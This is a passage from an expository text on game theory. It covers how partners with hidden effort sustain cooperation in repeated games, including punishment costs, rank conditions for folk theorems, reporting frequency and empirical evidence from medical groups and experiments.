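| 0.50 | 1 | 0.300 | 1.80 | 0.300 |

Efficient effort is close to the worst choice for the partners because it leaves a 29 percent chance of failure, and the punishments that deter shirking take away most of what they produce. The partners do best at one of the two extremes of effort, where they either need no punishment or never have to carry it out.

In the best equilibrium, each partner exerts an effort of 1/2 until the first failure, and both then play the one-period equilibrium forever. At that effort, failure happens only if someone shirks, so the punishment is never carried out. But ruling out accidental failure requires the partners to work 40 percent harder than is efficient. The threat deters shirking if the discount factor is at least about 0.982. The payoff stays at 0.300 for every higher discount factor below 1, then jumps to 0.357 when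 the partners don't discount at all.

Radner and colleagues show that the average of the two partners' equilibrium payoffs cannot exceed $1-q/4$, which is 0.300 here, even when the partners act differently. In the most lopsided efficient arrangement that both would accept, one partner does twice the work of the other and gets a payoff of zero. Even there, the average payoff is 0.301, which exceeds this limit, so no equilibrium is efficient however the partners divide the gains.

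The size of the loss depends on how quickly effort becomes burdensome. At $q=2.5$, the limit is 0.375, compared with an efficient value of 0.4. When $q$ is below about 2.79, the argument no longer rules out some of the lopsided efficient arrangements, but it still rules out the equal one if $q$ exceeds 2. When $q$ is 3 or more, the average payoff in a repeated game never exceeds the one-period equilibrium payoff.

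### What it costs to punish everyone

The same reasoning gives a simple formula when each partner can only work or shirk. Suppose two partners share equally in a success worth 15, and working costs each of them 4. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Each partner gets $0.8\times7.5-4=2$ when both work, but could get $0.4\times7.5=3$ by shirking while the other works. A partner who works alone loses 1, so in a single period both shirk and get nothing.

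In general, let $u$ be each partner's payoff when both work and $g$ the gain from shirking once. Bad news arrives with probability $p$ when both work and $Lp$ when one of them shirks. Let $v$ be the highest payoff in any equilibrium where the partners act alike, and suppose that bad news lowers each partner's future payoff by $D$, on the long-run scale. Shirking doesn't pay if

$$\delta\,(L-1)\,p\,D\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,g.$$

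After good news the partners can expect at most $v$, and after bad news at most $v-D$, so

$$v\le(1-\delta)u+\delta(v-pD).$$

Solving for $v$ and using the first condition gives

$$v\ \le\ u-\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,pD\ \le\ u-\frac{g}{L-1}.$$

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) derives this formula, which does not depend on the discount factor. In the example, $u=2$ and $g=1$, and a failure has probability 0.2 if both partners work and 0.6 if one shirks, so $L=3$ and each partner gets at most 1.5.

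It also explains the limit of 0.8 in the earlier noisy prisoners' dilemma. Cooperation gave a payoff of 1, and defecting added 1 to that but made a bad result six times as likely, so the best payoff was $1-1/5=0.8$.

The partners can reach 1.5 by holding a public lottery after each failure to decide whether cooperation continues or ends for good. The more patient they are, the lower the probability of ending it needs to be.

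| Discount factor | Chance that a failure ends cooperation | Average length of cooperation | Each partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 100% | 5 periods | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 27 periods | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.7% | 297 periods | 1.5 |

Patient partners cooperate for much longer, but they also care more about the distant date when cooperation ends, and the two effects cancel exactly. Below a discount factor of 0.625, even certain and permanent punishment is too weak to make the partners work.

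### Better evidence

The loss depends on $L$. It would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 if a failure were six times as likely after shirking, instead of three times, and it would vanish if a failure proved that someone had shirked. In Radner and colleagues' model, partners who work hard enough to rule out accidental failure ensure that any failure proves someone shirked.

When there are more than two possible results, patient partners should punish only the one that most strongly indicates shirking. For example, suppose work turns out poor, fair or good with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if both partners work, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 if one shirks. Poor work is four times as likely after shirking, so punishing it alone lowers each partner's payoff by $g/3$. Punishing fair work as well raises the loss to $g$, because a poor or fair result is only twice as likely after shirking.

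Levin's principal, facing the same probabilities, also withholds the bonus after fair work, which wastes nothing because the principal keeps the money. Partners who punish by destroying value want to punish as rarely as possible, even though each punishment then has to be harsher. *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for symmetric partnerships whose circumstances change over time. One of its conditions for better monitoring is a larger maximum likelihood ratio, which is the value of $L$ for the most incriminating signal.

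Partners might also hope to get better evidence by pooling results over many periods, as Radner's principal does. Chan and Zhang (2019), in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, explain why this doesn't help when everyone sees each result as it arrives. In the work-or-shirk example, motivating both partners for one period means that each loses 2.5 after a failure, or 0.5 on average. Over two periods:

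1. After an early success, the partners still need a reason to work in the second period, which costs each of them another 0.5 on average.
2. After an early failure, each partner's expected loss has to be 2.5 higher than after an early success, so it is at least 3.
3. The average is $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times3=1$, exactly twice the one-period loss.

If the partners instead punished only two failures in a row, any partner who had seen an early success would shirk. In Fuchs's model, the principal halves the loss in the same situation by not telling the agent the first result.

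### Other ways to divide the output

A different sharing rule cannot remove the loss either. In *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships*, Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi (2008) let two partners commit to any division of the output before they start. With the example's odds and costs, the best outcome the partners can achieve depends on how much a success is worth.

| Value of a success | Best arrangement | Does repetition help? |
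|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | Both work, with equal shares | No, since both would work in a single period |
| Between 13.3 and 20 | Both work until punishment begins, with equal shares | Yes, if they are patient enough |
| Between 10 and 13.3 | One partner works alone and keeps everything | No |

In the top row, a single period is efficient without an outsider. This is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem, which covers partners who can reduce their effort slightly, because partners here must either work fully or not at all. At a value of 15, efficient work would yield 4 in total, but patient partners get 3, and one partner working alone gets 2.

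Kobayashi and colleagues also let the shares change with past results, and find that this does not raise the total. Sufficiently patient partners also gain nothing from being allowed to throw output away, because they already punish themselves by ending cooperation, and they lose the same amount deterring shirking either way. For moderately patient partners, the threat of ending cooperation is too weak on its own, so they can gain by also threatening to throw output away.

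If the partners differ in ability, the more able one may have to accept less than the other. Suppose one partner working alone would succeed with probability 0.45 and the other with probability 0.35, and nothing else changes. The best rule gives the more able partner only 46 percent of the output and a payoff of 1.11, against 1.83 for the other. The less able partner needs a larger stake in success because he has more to gain from shirking, since his colleague may well succeed alone. Kobayashi and colleagues infer that an able partner with good outside offers will want compensation in some other form, such as a fixed payment or status. The combined payoff also falls slightly, from 3 to 2.94, which fits the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's view that partnerships work best among similar people.

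### Why a principal avoids the loss

Radner and colleagues trace the difference between agency and partnership to the number of people whose effort is hidden. If the others could see a partner's effort, they would punish that partner only for shirking, which never happens in equilibrium. When effort is hidden, a partner has to do worse after bad results than after good ones, even when working as agreed.

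In the example, each partner's prospects must be 2.5 better after a success than after a failure. For a partner to get 2 on average, a success must therefore add 0.5 and a failure must subtract 2, as in the first section's contract. If only one partner's effort is hidden, the other partner, like a principal, can supply the 0.5 after a success and receive the 2 after a failure. The total then stays at its maximum, and the other partner breaks even on average.

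If both partners' efforts are hidden, each needs the extra 0.5 after a success, but their combined payoffs would then exceed what efficient work can produce. They can provide the reward only by aiming for a payoff 0.5 lower, which is 1.5. After a failure, either partner may have shirked, so a payment from one to the other could reward a shirker. Instead, both lose 2.5, and neither receives what the other loses.

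The principal faces the same loss when no one else can judge the work. In the earlier example of private evaluations, that loss was also 0.5 per period.

The partners' loss depends on results that implicate them equally. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, say Radner and colleagues' example is inefficient because it has only two possible results but many possible levels of effort, so very different combinations of effort give the same odds of each result. In some cartel models, by contrast, a similar loss arises only because the analyst requires all firms to act alike. It disappears if the firms are patient and may treat each other differently.

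## What restores incentives between partners

Partners waste value when a bad result implicates all of them equally. If the result gives some evidence of who shirked, the partner who looks responsible can compensate the other, and their total payoff stays the same.

### Results that point to one partner

Suppose one partner handles sales and the other handles production. In each period, each side of the business fails with probability 0.1 if the partner running it works and 0.4 if that partner shirks. Each partner gets 0.6 a period if both work, 0.9 by shirking while the other works, −0.3 by working while the other shirks, and nothing if neither works. A partner therefore gains 0.3 by shirking, whatever the other does.

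The partners agree that whoever's side fails pays the other 1. Shirking raises the chance of having to pay by 0.3, which exactly cancels the gain from shirking, and any payment above 1 makes working strictly better. When both work, each is as likely to receive the payment as to make it, so both keep the full 0.6 on average. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, presents this scheme and adds the threat that cooperation ends for good if a partner refuses to pay. With a payment of 1, that threat is enough to make partners pay if the discount factor is at least 0.625.

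If the partners learned only that something had failed, they would have to punish both. If one partner shirks, the chance of at least one failure rises from 0.19 to 0.46. By the loss formula in the last section, partners who act alike could get at most 0.39 each with only this information.

Payments between partners can restore incentives even when the evidence doesn't establish who was at fault. Suppose a partner who shirks also raises the other partner's chance of failure, from 0.1 to 0.2. The shirker then pays more often but also receives more often, so the payment has to rise to 1.5 and the required discount factor to about 0.71. Cooperation still wastes nothing. This arrangement fails only if shirking raises both partners' chances of failure equally, because any payment that deters one partner from shirking then encourages the other to shirk.

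### The folk theorem and its rank conditions

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin generalised this idea in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994). A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. The paper's central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same odds of public results as a deviation by the other.

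One can check the condition by listing the odds of every result under each possible deviation.

| | No failure | Sales only | Production only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sales partner shirks | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Production partner shirks | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

No row is a weighted sum of the other two, so the table has rank 3. Economists call this pairwise full rank. If two partners have $m$ and $n$ possible actions, the rank must be $m+n-1$. We subtract 1 because the agreed actions appear in both partners' lists. In the last section's example, where the partners see only success or failure, the two rows for shirking are identical, so the rank is 2 and the condition fails.

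A related condition, individual full rank, applies to each player separately. It requires that, for each of a player's actions, no mixture of that player's other actions produces the same odds, so that every deviation can be detected.

yyasuda (2005), in *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)*, sets out three versions of the theorem. In the first, different players' deviations are distinguishable whatever definite actions the players are supposed to take. Patient players can then sustain anything that all of them prefer to a one-period equilibrium. The second version reaches the same conclusion from a single combination of actions with pairwise full rank, which may involve randomising. Almost every game has such a combination if there are at least as many public results as any two players have actions between them. The third version also covers payoffs below the one-period equilibrium,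 and for this it adds individual full rank for every combination of definite actions.

These conditions are purely qualitative. Weak evidence requires more patience, but it doesn't change what very patient players can achieve in the limit.

### Paying without money

The theorem holds without money, since partners can compensate each other through future treatment. A partner whose side failed could work alone for a period while the other rests. In the example, this is wasteful if both would otherwise have worked, because the partner working alone loses 0.9 and the one resting gains only 0.3.

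The partners can avoid most of this waste by planning some rest from the start. If each rests in 10 percent of periods while the other works, each gets 0.54 on average instead of 0.6. The partner whose side fails can then give up one of these planned rests to the other. The partner who gives it up gets −0.3 in that period instead of 0.9, and the other gets 0.9 instead of −0.3, so their combined payoff is unchanged.

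The partners compensate each other from a reserve of planned rests. Luck shifts the balance between them by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of periods, so more patient partners, who in effect have a longer future, can reserve a smaller share of it. This fits the rate that Sugaya and Wolitzky found for payoff frontiers with kinks.

### When partners are unsure of each other's patience

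Most of these equilibria rest on the assumption that the partners know the discount factor exactly. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study which agreements partners can sustain without this knowledge. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies are optimal at every discount factor above some threshold.

The requirement matters most when partners randomise. In one example, two partners get 2 each if both work, and either can gain 1 by shirking. Good news has probability 0.9 if both work, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. If the partners never randomise, they can get at most 1 each on average, however patient they are. They can raise this to 1.04 if each shirks at random about 5 percent of the time. When one partner shirks, bad news becomes far more likely if the other does too, so the partners gain more from the better evidence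 than they lose from occasional shirking.

But a partner randomises only when working and shirking are exactly equally attractive. Shirking gives a higher payoff today, so working must lead to better prospects, whose value depends on the discount factor. If the partners misjudge that factor even slightly, one of them will strictly prefer to work or to shirk. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that without a public lottery, in almost all games with public results, players in a Blackwell equilibrium either do not randomise or play an equilibrium of the one-period game.

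A folk theorem still holds for Blackwell equilibria if every combination of pure actions has pairwise full rank and a technical condition lets the players use public results as a lottery. It covers a somewhat smaller range of payoffs, because players can no longer use punishments that rely on finely tuned randomising. The payment scheme for sales and production still works, because a partner who is willing to pay at one discount factor is also willing to pay at any higher one.

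An agreement that is robust in this sense can still be wasteful. In the last section, partners with a discount factor of 0.9 ended cooperation after 19 percent of failures and got 1.5 each. The same rule deters shirking at every higher discount factor, but at 0.99 it gives them only 0.43 each because it ends cooperation much sooner than necessary.

Incentives are hardest to restore when each partner privately sees a separate signal and the signals are independent given the partners' actions. In that case, for a class of games that includes the prisoners' dilemma, the only Blackwell equilibrium is to play the one-period equilibrium forever. Neither partner can tell whether the other has seen a bad signal and is about to punish, so a partner will punish or forgive as agreed only when indifferent between the two.

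### Patience, shorter periods and faster reports

When partners can't tell who shirked, the timing of decisions and reports matters. If everyone could see everyone's actions, becoming more patient, adjusting effort more often and learning results sooner would all have the same effect, because each would make the punishment for shirking come sooner relative to the partners' patience. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed in their 1991 article that when monitoring is noisy, more patience always helps cooperation, but adjusting effort more often or learning results sooner makes it harder for partners who are already patient.

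Slower reports help because they let partners pool evidence, as Fuchs's principal does by evaluating less often. In the last section's work-or-shirk example, reporting every second period raises patient partners' payoff from 1.5 to about 1.75 each, and every third period to about 1.83. But the required discount factor also rises, from 0.625 to about 0.89 and then to about 0.97. As in Fuchs's model, this works only if nobody sees the results early.

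Shorter periods leave partners with less evidence about each decision. How much this weakens incentives depends on how information arrives. *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) illustrates this with one partnership and three kinds of business. Each partner's effort costs 5 a month. Each partner's share of revenue is 7 if both work, 4 if one does and nothing if neither does. Both get 2 when both work, but a partner who shirks while the other works gets 4, so in a single period both shirk.

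In one of the businesses, good news is rare and comes as large orders. The partners expect eight orders a month if both work and five if one shirks. If they always act alike, their only useful evidence is a period without any orders.

| Length of a period | Chance of no orders if both work | Chance of no orders if one shirks | Best payoff for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.03% | 0.7% | 1.90 |
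| 1/2 month | 2% | 8% | 1.43 |
| 1/4 month | 14% | 29% | 0.21 |
| 1/10 month | 45% | 61% | 0 |

The payoffs assume very patient partners, with a discount rate of about half a percent a month. As periods get shorter, a period without orders becomes normal even when both partners work, and the loss from punishing it then exceeds the gain from cooperation.

**Rare bad news.** In another business, revenue is steady except for occasional costly breakdowns. These happen on average 0.25 times a month if both partners work and 3.25 times a month if one shirks. Partners who choose effort monthly can react only when a month has at least three breakdowns, which happens with probability 0.2 percent if both work and 63 percent if one shirks. Patient partners can therefore get close to 2 each.

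If the partners adjust their effort from minute to minute, several breakdowns in one period are too rare to matter. They also see each breakdown as it happens, so they can't pool the evidence. But a single breakdown is still 13 times as likely when someone shirks, however short the period. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that shirking is deterred if each partner loses future payoffs worth 2/3 after a breakdown. With a breakdown every four months, this lowers each partner's payoff by about 0.17 a month, to 1.83.

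### News that arrives continuously

The third business has many small customers, so sales form an almost continuous stream. Monthly sales average 8 if both partners work and 5 if one shirks, with a standard deviation of 1. Over a whole month, that difference is strong evidence of shirking, but over one minute, shirking shifts expected sales by only about 0.014 standard deviations. Even a one-minute result four standard deviations below normal is only about 6 percent more likely if someone has shirked. To deter shirking by punishing such results, the partners would each have to give up about 32 a month, but working together brings them only 2.

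Mirrlees's single-period principal could use even harsher penalties, triggered by even more extreme results. Partners can't do this because the most they can lose is the value of the partnership. For any fixed period length, they can still get close to a payoff of 2 if they are patient enough, but at any fixed discount rate they can't once the periods are short enough. Assuming very patient players and assuming very frequent play can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same partnership.

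Continuous news is still useful for transfers. In this business, sales don't show who shirked, so transfers can't make both partners work at once. The partners can instead take turns working. The one who works gets 4 in revenue at a cost of 5, so needs a further reward worth 1. The idle partner can provide it by accepting worse prospects after high sales and better ones after low sales. This weakens the idle partner's incentive to work, which doesn't matter because that partner isn't supposed to work. Together the partners get 3 a month, compared with 4 if both worked.

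| How news arrives | Best payoff each if partners always act alike | Best average payoff if they may act differently |
|---|---|---|
| Rare bad news | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Rare good news | 0 | 1.5 |
| Continuous news | 0 | 1.5 |

These are limits for patient partners who adjust their effort very often. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that it can be best for one partner to work alone, but in their model this happens when a success is worth too little to motivate two people. Here joint work is more valuable, and the partners give it up because they cannot enforce it.

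The failure of continuous news also disappears if shirking makes results more volatile, as Fudenberg and Levine (2005) show in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. Their model has one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones. As with partners who act alike, punishment can't work by transferring value to someone else.

For example, suppose careless work leaves the average result unchanged but raises its standard deviation by half. A result more than four of the original standard deviations from the average, in either direction, is then about 120 times as likely after careless work as after careful work, whether the period lasts a minute or a month. More extreme results are even stronger evidence of carelessness. Patient players can therefore cooperate with almost no loss in the limit of frequent play.

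If careful work is more volatile than shirking, the evidence of shirking is much weaker. The strongest evidence is a result very close to the average, but with the two standard deviations reversed, such a result is at most 1.5 times as likely after shirking as after careful work. Cooperation therefore survives only if the temptation to shirk is small. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that the standard assumption, that effort changes the average but not the variance, is a knife-edge case. Their result also depends on players seeing only the total at the end of each period. If players could watch every movement in between, they could measure the volatility directly.

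### Effort with lasting effects

In all these partnerships, effort affects only current results. In *Partnership with Persistence* (2019), João Ramos and Tomasz Sadzik study partners whose hidden efforts build up a lasting stock, such as a reputation or a customer base. The partners observe only profits, which depend on this stock. They act alike and news is continuous, which would rule out cooperation if effort had no lasting effect.

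Without lasting effects, the partners have no reason to work when their prospects are best. As in the last section, they can't reward good results with anything better, and when news arrives continuously, punishing bad results would destroy too much value. Reaching that point is therefore worth less to them.

If effort has lasting effects, work done when the partners' prospects don't respond to news also raises profits later, when their prospects have changed and respond to news again. This deferred reward can keep both partners working. Ramos and Sadzik find that it helps if profits are a noisy guide to the stock built up by past effort, which is another case in which slower information supports cooperation. If the partners could see the stock almost perfectly, they would learn about today's effort at once and learn nothing more about it from later profits.

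### Two firms with hidden inputs

A principal may also have work to do that the agent can't see. For instance, a manufacturer depends on a supplier's care with parts, while the supplier depends on the manufacturer's design and forecasts. Economists call this double moral hazard. Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor study it in *Partnership in a Dynamic Production System with Unobservable Actions and Noncontractible Output* (2006). In their model, courts can't enforce payments based on output, and today's actions can affect later costs.

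They find that the best informal agreement has a simple form that doesn't depend on history, as in Levin's model of one-sided hidden effort. But unlike in Levin's model with publicly observed results, the firms may have to end the relationship with some probability after poor performance.

A variant of the last section's example shows why. A success is worth 15 to the buyer and a failure is worth nothing. Success has probability 0.8 if both firms do their part and 0.4 if only one does. The supplier's effort costs 6 and the buyer's costs 2. The supplier will work only if it is 15 better off after a success than after a failure, and the buyer only if it is 5 better off. These differences total 20, but a success brings in only 15. Payments between the firms can divide the 15 in any way but can't increase it. The other 5 has to come from joint value that the firms lose after a failure.

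With a discount factor of 0.9, the following agreement works:

- The buyer pays the supplier a fixed 0.8 each period.
- After a success, the buyer pays another 10.
- After a failure, the supplier pays the buyer 2, and the firms then end the relationship with probability 0.19.

The supplier gets an average of 1.8 per period and the buyer 1.2, for a total of 3. The total would be 4 if they could trust each other to work. If only the supplier's effort were hidden, the buyer would need no incentive, and a larger gap between the two payments could replace the threat to end the relationship.

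The firms can also reduce the loss by finding out who caused a failure, for instance by inspecting each other's processes. Plambeck and Taylor find that this can greatly improve performance. If the buyer's actions don't affect future conditions, knowing who was responsible removes the need for termination entirely; otherwise, termination may still be necessary. Firms therefore have a reason to open their factories to each other besides learning better methods.

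### Evidence on partnerships

Medical groups are a natural place to study these problems because doctors often share their revenue. Gaynor and Gertler (1995), in *Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships*, found that doctors in American group practices were less productive when their pay depended more on the group's revenue and less on their own. Groups whose members were more averse to risk shared more. These findings support the basic prediction that sharing reduces effort, and suggest that partners knowingly accept some lost effort in return for insurance. They are less informative about repeated-game punishments, since a medical group can count each doctor's patients and pay accordingly.

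Laboratory experiments can control what the partners see. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had participants play a repeated prisoners' dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. In the main treatments, it reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and the game continued after each round with probability 7/8. Players saw the resulting move but not their partner's original choice. When cooperation was profitable enough to be an equilibrium, many players waited for a second or third defection before retaliating, and many later returned to cooperation.

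This is roughly how people should treat noisy evidence, according to the theory. Waiting for two defections filters out many accidents, and a temporary punishment wastes less than a permanent one. Players who ended cooperation at the first bad result would have lost most of its value to mistakes. But the players knew whose move had gone wrong, so the experiment doesn't test the harder case in which either player could be responsible for a bad result.

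Partners can also invest too little even when they see everything. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger ran an experiment in early 2025 with 606 students at Purdue University (*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, 2025). Pairs played matches of three rounds. In each round, each player first decided whether to pay 15 points to raise the pair's "team skill", which started at 87, for the rest of the match. After seeing each other's decision, each chose between a team task and a safe individual task. If both chose the team task, each earned the current team skill in points, but a player who chose it alone earned only 17. The individual task always paid 73.

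Each investment raised team skill by 2 to 20 points, depending on the match. If the increase was 10, an investment in the last round cost the investor 15 and brought each player 10, so the pair gained but the investor lost. In earlier rounds the benefit lasted longer, so a selfish player had more reason to invest.

Players invested 65 percent of the time and chose the team task 86 percent of the time, but only 43 percent of matches were fully efficient. Each extra point of team skill per investment raised the investment rate by about 4 percentage points. The rate fell by about 8 points from one round to the next, and it fell most where the theory predicts that selfish players stop investing.

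There was also an efficient equilibrium, in which a pair switches to the individual task whenever someone fails to invest. Gill and colleagues argue that it is harder to sustain because carrying out the punishment hurts both players. The shortfall comes from shared returns, as in a single-period partnership. Hidden effort can't explain it, since the players saw every investment.

The partners' traits also mattered. Before the main game, the students played seven simple coordination games, and they later took a test of how well they could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. A pair was about 5 percentage points more likely to achieve full efficiency if its average score on the emotion test was one standard deviation higher, and about 7 points more likely if its willingness to coordinate in the earlier games was one standard deviation higher. General reasoning ability had only a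 weak effect on investment.
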